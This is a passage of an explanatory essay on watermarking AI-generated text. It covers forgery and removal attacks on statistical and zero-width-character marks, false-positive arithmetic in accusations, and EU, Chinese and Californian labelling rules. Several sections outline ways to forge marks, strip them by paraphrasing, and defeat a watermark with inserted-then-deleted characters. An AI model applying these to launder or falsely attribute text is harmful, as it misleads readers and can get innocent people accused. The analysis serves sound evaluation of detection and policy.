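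This caught most of the forgeries in which the attacker pushed the public score as high as possible. A more careful attacker, who could see token scores and stopped sooner, fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time. Of all this attacker's forgeries, 44.7% also got past both private tests. The defence is useful, but a provider that publishes token scores would still take a considerable risk.

### When the mark outlasts the meaning

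A forger can also change the meaning of genuine watermarked text. Suppose a chatbot's answer describes a medicine as safe for children, and 72 of its 100 tokens are green. Replacing "safe" with "fatal" lowers the expected z-score only from 4.4 to 4.3, still above a cut-off of 4. The detector correctly indicates that most of the wording came from the model, but a reader may take this as proof that the model gave the dangerous advice.

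The two-key defence doesn't help here, because an edit made without looking at the scores weakens both halves equally. Whitemark doesn't help either, because its detector ignores the words.

A mark robust enough to survive changes to a few words will also survive when those changes reverse the text's meaning. A detector that only counts tokens or spaces can't distinguish a corrected spelling from a changed diagnosis.

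A signature over the exact text would fail after either edit. That prevents this kind of forgery, but anyone can invalidate the signature by changing a comma. Milis and colleagues describe attempts to build a publicly checkable signature into the model's word choices. Some work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and others are impractical for text with few plausible word choices. No existing design combines speed, robustness, public verification and cryptographic protection against forgery.

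As a compromise, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* proposes putting two watermarks in the same text, one that survives editing and one that breaks easily. If only the robust one remains, the provider can say that the text probably came from its model and has changed since, but not who changed it or whether the change was harmless.

A second trade-off is that using more preceding tokens to determine the green list makes the watermark harder to learn but does not protect it against paraphrasing. Jovanović and colleagues saw this in two schemes that both used three preceding tokens. In one, the list depended on all three, and an ordinary paraphrasing program removed the mark from 71–92% of texts. In the other, the list usually depended on only one of the three, and the same program removed the mark from at most 3% of texts.

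But the apparent advantage of the second scheme disappeared once an attacker had learned the watermark. Using what the attacker had learned, the paraphraser removed the mark from 76% to 90% of the texts. A provider therefore can't assume that an easily forged watermark will at least be hard to remove.

### Written by a model or processed by one

A genuine watermark can support a false accusation if a person wrote the text and a model then edited it. Anthropic acknowledges its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

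Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns that a brief written by a lawyer and sent to Claude for grammar or translation may carry the same type of mark as one Claude drafted from scratch. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the similar example of a press release that a communications team drafts and then has Claude clean up or translate.

The warning is sound for translation but too broad for grammar correction, since light proofreading leaves almost no watermark. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* suggests that cleaning up the prose can add a watermark because the model generates the whole text again. But a model that copies a sentence has almost no choice of words, so generating the text again isn't enough to add one. The risk grows with how much the model rephrases.

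A filter that adds invisible characters has no such gradation. If a student asks a chatbot to correct one comma and the chatbot returns the whole essay, Whitemark changes every space in it. The corrected essay is then marked as heavily as one the chatbot wrote itself. A signed credential could distinguish the two, because its manifest can record whether the software created or edited the text, provided the software records this accurately.

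Mikros (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that programs which judge AI use from writing style have high false-positive rates for non-native English writers. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, but it can still flag these writers more often because they have more reason to use a model for translation. Whether using a model this way breaks a rule depends on the assignment.

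### Errors by chance

Even if nobody forges a mark or uses a model for translation, some unmarked texts will score above the cut-off. How much this matters depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a test catches half of them. The table compares two false-positive rates for the other 800. It assumes the test still catches half at the lower rate, although a stricter cut-off would normally catch fewer.

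| | 1% | 3 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Other essays flagged | 8 | 0.024 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 7.4% | 0.02% |
| Share of unflagged essays that are AI-written | 11.2% | 11.1% |

At the higher rate, about one flagged student in 14 is innocent. The 1% figure is the share of innocent students who get flagged, so it would be a mistake to tell a disciplinary panel that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. At the lower rate, the university would expect one false flag in about 42 batches of this size.

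When AI text is rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are false. In an example by Phan and colleagues, one document in a thousand carries a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Among a million documents, it flags about 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

Phan and colleagues also warn about detectors that accept many keys, since each key is another chance for an unmarked text to match. Suppose a provider gives each of 1,000 customers a separate key with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. If the errors are independent, about 3% of unmarked texts will match at least one key. In the batch of 1,000 essays, that would be about 24 false flags.

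A low rate of chance errors can also lead people to underestimate the other causes of false accusations. Suppose 16 of the 800 students wrote their essays in another language and had a watermarked model translate them. If the detector catches half of those essays, it flags eight students who did their own thinking and drafting, the same number that the 1% error rate flags by chance. Lowering the false-positive rate would not protect these students, because their essays do carry the mark.

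### What a positive or negative result supports

Detecting an unkeyed character mark shows only that the text contains certain characters. If they form a valid payload, someone probably inserted them on purpose, but anyone who had seen the mark could have done so. A valid keyed code bound to the text supports the stronger conclusion that someone with the key marked this exact wording.

A strong statistical result suggests that a particular model chose many of the words, unless someone forged the watermark. It doesn't show who had the ideas, whether the text has changed since, or whether using the model was wrong. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should look for evidence that helps distinguish between the possible explanations.

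| Possible explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Characters that appear only in times, quotations or foreign punctuation |
| Forgery | An earlier copy without the mark, or unequal public and private scores |
| Editing or translation | Drafts in the writer's own words or another language |
| Chance | A score just above the cut-off, in a short text or after checking many keys |

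The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequence. Phan and colleagues distinguish an internal flag, a content label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution, which call for different standards of proof. According to Mikros, US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider the method's known or potential error rate, along with testing, peer review, standards and acceptance among specialists. A watermark's designer can calculate the rate of chance errors, but there is no comparable formula for forgery, which depends on who has a motive and access to enough marked text.

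A negative result is usually weak evidence that a person wrote the text. In the illustration, an essay picked at random has a 20% chance of being AI-written, and one that the test doesn't flag still has an 11% chance. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that someone could have Claude write a piece, swap in a few synonyms and avoid being flagged. A few synonyms could plausibly be enough for a paragraph, but a long essay would need more changes.

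A negative result can be much stronger evidence against a narrow claim. Suppose someone publishes a 1,000-token text and says it is an unedited answer from a model that marks all its output. If such answers normally have 72% green tokens, the text should score about 13.9. A score near zero would be strong evidence that the claim is false, provided the detector has the right key and the subject allowed enough choice of words. It would not show that a person wrote the text, since another model could have produced it.

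## What provenance rules ask of text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce. Providers must use a machine-readable format and make sure that people can detect the output as AI-generated or AI-altered. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but the technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

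Two later documents add detail. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that providers can sign up to. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 June. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July and explain how the Commission interprets Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

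Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply. Non-signatories have to persuade national authorities, case by case, that another method is adequate.

The rules take effect in stages. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August had to comply at once, while an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave older systems until 2 December. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the aim is to let people check a text without running every provider's detector.

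### Which texts need a mark

Bontcheva and colleagues define "very short text" as anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Such text needs no watermark because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), had listed very short text and software code as open questions. The guidelines now exclude source code and short strings such as single words and image captions.

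Two hundred tokens is a sensible minimum for unedited text, but editing can bring a text of that length below the detection cut-off. With a green-list watermark and 72% green tokens, a 200-token text scores 6.2, well above a cut-off of 4. If someone then replaces a fifth of the tokens without knowing the lists, the expected score drops to 3.98, and the detector would miss the text about half the time.

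The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission gives grammar correction, light stylistic polishing and translation as examples. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

A statistical watermark can't reflect this distinction, since a model's translation carries the mark even though the law doesn't require one. A positive detector result therefore doesn't show that the law required the text to be marked.

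Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to tell readers that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore lawfully publish a reviewed, AI-drafted article without a visible label, though a detector may still find the watermark in it.

### One layer or two

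For most media, the Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. This includes what Bontcheva and colleagues call containerised text, such as a Word document or a PDF. Free-form text, a bare sequence of characters such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark because, they say, it cannot carry metadata.

That is literally wrong, since C2PA's invisible selectors can carry an entire signed manifest in free-form text. But it is a reasonable judgement about what a regulator can depend on, because one command deletes the manifest and the people who maintain Unicode object to the method. In practice, a provider doesn't have to put a signed credential in plain text, and one that does must still add a watermark.

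The Code's distinction between containerised and free-form text is hard to apply on the web. It lists HTML files as an example of the first and text shown on a website as an example of the second, but a chatbot's answer in a browser is both. The case is clearer if the user exports the answer as a Word document, which needs both layers.

Signatories also agree to preserve metadata in content that users submit, if the metadata follows an open standard and preserving it is feasible. This could conflict with security filters that delete invisible characters, since they would also delete any C2PA manifest encoded in those characters. The Code makes an exception for legitimate processing, such as security audits, which probably covers these filters.

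### The study for the Commission

The Commission ordered three technical studies to inform the Code, according to the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). The one on text is Puccetti's, completed in January 2026, between the first and second drafts. It compares five kinds of technique:

- Watermarking, which influences the model's choice of tokens.
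- Structural marking, which changes the model's weights so that its output carries a pattern.
- Metadata, assumed to be digitally signed.
- Logging, in which the provider keeps a copy of everything the model writes and searches it for similar text.
- AI-generated text detection, which looks for traces of machine writing without relying on a mark.

Puccetti rates each on several five-point scales. The table gives four of these ratings as numbers, with 5 the best.

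| Technique | Accuracy | Survives editing | Hard to learn and forge | Works across providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Structural marking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Metadata | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Logging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| AI-generated text detection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings are one expert's judgement, not measurements, but they support the study's main finding that no technique meets every requirement. Signed metadata comes closest to perfect accuracy but is the worst at surviving an edit. None of the five techniques can work across providers unless providers cooperate with one another and with regulators.

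Character marks don't have their own row in the table. Puccetti mentions credentials in zero-width characters only as an early-stage way to attach metadata to text. Text recognition or simple editing can remove these credentials.

Puccetti's recommendations depend on how the model is used. For a general-purpose chatbot, Puccetti suggests metadata and watermarking, with logging and AI-generated text detection as possible additions. An assistant for a particular product could use watermarking, and sensitive material such as AI-written medical documents could carry metadata. Models with published weights could use structural marking, since anyone running such a model can switch off a watermark added during generation.

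Combining a credential with a watermark helps, but it doesn't stop a forger who deletes the credential before changing a few words.

Puccetti also proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, with a public page where anyone could submit a text. The verifier would first check for valid metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted third parties would run such services.

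False positives would add up quickly in this design. Puccetti notes that researchers most often report detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a hundred detectors each had that rate and their errors were independent, 63% of human-written texts would trigger at least one of them. At a rate of one in a million, which Puccetti says may be desirable for busy providers, about one text in 10,000 would. A verifier that knew which detector to run would avoid most of this problem.

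### How a character mark measures up

A character mark does well on the effectiveness requirement. Bontcheva and colleagues ask whether people can use the detector and understand its result, and they set no numerical target. Software on a phone could read a published invisible code and display the provider's name, so the reader would not have to interpret a probability.

The European Commission defines reliability as accuracy in normal conditions across the range of content that the system produces. By this definition, a character mark with a long checksum is more reliable than a statistical one, because it almost never appears by accident and works even in a 20-word answer or a list of dates.

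Zero-width marking fails on robustness. Under the Code, marks should withstand ordinary changes, including homoglyph substitution, inserting and deleting characters, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. Invisible characters survive some smaller edits but not paraphrasing, translation or printing. Providers must also consider deliberate attacks, and the obvious one, removing the characters, takes a single command. A statistical watermark doesn't survive every change on the list either, but it weakens gradually.

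On interoperability, the character mark is ahead again. Anyone can read it from a published alphabet, whereas most statistical watermarks require a secret key.

A character mark's three good results don't make up for the missing fourth. Under the Code, a provider's marks are assessed together, so a character mark could supplement a statistical watermark. But the one layer that free-form text needs must be difficult to separate from the content, and character marks are among the easiest to separate.

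A small company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model has a better excuse than most for marking text with zero-width characters. It may have no control over the model's token choices, so these characters could be the only mark it can add without changing the words. This excuse probably wouldn't satisfy a regulator, because the European Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective standard that doesn't depend on one provider's resources. The company can instead choose a model whose maker already watermarks the output and rely on that watermark, but it remains legally responsible if the watermark is inadequate.

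### Could it serve as a signpost?

A character mark has a better chance of meeting the February 2027 requirement. Signatories to the Code can make their detectors interoperable in four ways: a standard interface for sending texts to the right detector, a detector shared by a group of providers, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content, or another method that works comparably well. A signpost identifies which provider's detector to use, but not whether the text is AI-generated. Bontcheva and colleagues mention an imperceptible machine-readable mark as one way to make a signpost.

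There is a case for using invisible characters here. A signpost is meant to be public, so it doesn't matter that anyone can read it, and it needs very little space. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers. Eight bits would be enough to number them all, with room for 153 more. Using four different zero-width characters, a provider could write those eight bits as a sequence of four characters. It could repeat this signpost after every sentence, so that even a short quotation would contain one.

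Losing the signpost would do limited harm, because the statistical watermark would remain and a checker could still try every detector. A forged signpost would send the checker to a detector that found nothing. A genuine signpost would also spare users from submitting a private document to dozens of companies to find out which one, if any, had generated it.

One argument against signposts is that they may be missing from the texts that matter most. Someone trying to pass off AI text as their own will delete the signpost, and an email program may delete it even when the sender doesn't mean to hide anything. The checker then has to try every detector, which signposts were meant to avoid. A false signpost could also hide a genuine watermark. If a student changes the code for one provider to the code for another, a checker that relies on it will run the wrong detector and report no mark. A careful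 checker would therefore have to try the other detectors after every negative result, so the signpost would save time only when it was genuine.

People may also mistake a marker that only shows where to check a text's origin for proof of that origin. Pasting four invisible characters into a rival's article is much easier than forging a statistical watermark, and a browser add-on that then displayed "Made with" and a company's name would make the article look AI-generated. The Code requires safeguards against misuse. It also forbids an interoperability solution that weakens other watermarks, which zero-width characters inside words can do if the detector doesn't remove them first.

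A character signpost could be a useful shortcut for honest copies, as long as software never presents the signpost itself as a result. It makes more sense to add it to a shared interface than to replace the interface with it, because the interface also works on text that has lost its invisible characters.

### Who can check a text

Under the Code, detection is normally free and open to anyone who may encounter the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run, but it can never charge regulators, journalists, researchers, schools or civil society groups.

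Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text. Because these are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard. This reduces the risk of forgery and of amateurs misreading a weak score. It also creates an imbalance, because the list of experts includes educational organisations but not students who want to check an essay before handing it in.

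Other rules in the Code could help someone facing an accusation. The detector must show, where feasible, whether its result came from metadata, a watermark or another method. On request, it must provide a signed record with the time and a hash of the submitted text, so that nobody can later claim the result belonged to a different version. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks.

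The Code doesn't set a maximum error rate. Providers have to measure and report their error rates on varied texts, but until regulators recognise common benchmarks, each can use its own tests. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's detector is much worse than the other's.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

According to the European Commission (2026), all three companies have signed the provider section of the Code, as have Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. They came to adopt text watermarking in different ways.

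Google was marking Gemini's text well before the law required it, and published code that lets others build their own version of SynthID-Text. But public detection was still limited in August 2025, when Puccetti found that Google's detection service had a waiting list and that no major provider offered ordinary users an easy way to check text. Anthropic waited until the law applied, and its private preview for selected groups is close to what the Code allows.

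OpenAI had a working text watermark years earlier and decided not to release it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it marked their text and a rival didn't.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the method held up against local edits but not against translation, rewriting by another model, or a trick in which a user asks the model to insert a special character between words and then deletes those characters. The trick works because the extra characters were part of the context when the model chose each word, but are missing from the text the detector checks. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their own.

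OpenAI announced a watermark in October 2026, although neither objection has gone away. The obvious explanation is the law. It also removes much of the commercial risk, because users who leave one large provider over its watermark will find one at the others too. By the time the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, all three companies had announced text watermarks.

AI developers don't all face the same pressure to mark text. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list of signatories on 18 November. They still have to comply with the Act if they offer their systems in the EU, but people can use their published models to produce unmarked text and paraphrases.

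### Marking the model, not the user

A provider could easily make its mark identify the customer. Numbering a billion accounts takes 30 bits, which fit in a string of 15 zero-width characters if each is one of four kinds. Statistical watermarks can carry an account number too. Puccetti describes research that combines such a watermark with logs so that a provider could trace a passage to the user who requested it.

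According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) is meant to show how content was made, not who made it, so providers shouldn't process information about the creator to mark or detect text. In the terms used earlier, the law requires a watermark but doesn't support turning it into a fingerprint.

The Code applies the same principle to the surrounding systems. A provider that logs its output must limit the log to that output, give users control over what it stores, and respect the protection of journalists' sources. A provider must also delete text submitted to its detector as soon as the check is finished. Metadata shouldn't contain private information unless strictly necessary or requested by the user, and it should preferably go in a separate field if included.

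Even if everyone follows these rules, signed metadata could still help identify a user. It includes the time of signing where the system has a clock. If the provider also keeps ordinary account records, an exact time could narrow the possible users to a few, or to one. The metadata would contain no name, but the provider, or a court that obtained its records, could supply it.

These rules don't restrict an employer who fingerprints a memo to catch a leaker. Article 50(2) covers the output of AI systems, and the employer's marks fall under data protection and employment law.

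### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text and rely much more on visible notices. Chatbot providers must put a notice in or near the text or display one in the interface. Files must also carry metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them, so a plain paragraph copied by a user may carry none of the mandatory labels.

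The Chinese and EU rules also differ on privacy. In China, a user can ask for output without the visible notice, but the provider must then record who received it and keep the record for at least six months. An EU provider isn't supposed to process a user's identity for marking.

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. Its start date moved from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rule. A 300-word chatbot answer therefore needs a hidden watermark in the EU, a visible notice in China and no mark under the California law.

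### Whether the law should require text marks

The main argument against a mandate is that it would mostly catch people who don't intend to deceive anyone. The Commission's stated aims include reducing deception, manipulation and fraud, but a fraudster has every reason to paraphrase the text or use an unmarked model, and both are easy. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a cover letter has no reason to do either and may not know the mark exists. Goedecke's view that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove is a little too strong for long documents, but nearly right for anyone with access to a second model.

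A mandate could even make fraud easier. If people come to expect a mark on AI text, they may trust a text that has none. The 200-token threshold makes this worse, since many scam messages and social media posts are shorter.

A mark is still useful because a great deal of AI text reaches readers unaltered. Suppose a website receives 10,000 long articles, of which 3,000 came from watermarked models and 1,500 of those are unedited. A detector that finds 95% of the unedited ones identifies 1,425 articles. With a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag, on average, fewer than one of the 7,000 others. The website would then know that at least about 14% of the articles are AI-written, though not the full share. A company collecting training data could use the same result to leave out machine-written text.

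Article 50(2) also weakens the objection. It requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, so a provider isn't in breach merely because its mark can be removed. Google's tests of SynthID-Text also showed that watermarking has only a modest effect on speed and quality.

The reply is convincing for uses that need only a minimum count or a hint about where to look, but much less convincing for fraud, which is one of the law's main justifications. Whether the mandate does more good than harm will depend largely on how people treat unmarked text, and the Code leaves much of that unregulated. It encourages providers to teach users how to interpret detection results, but it doesn't require them to warn that a negative result is not evidence of human authorship.
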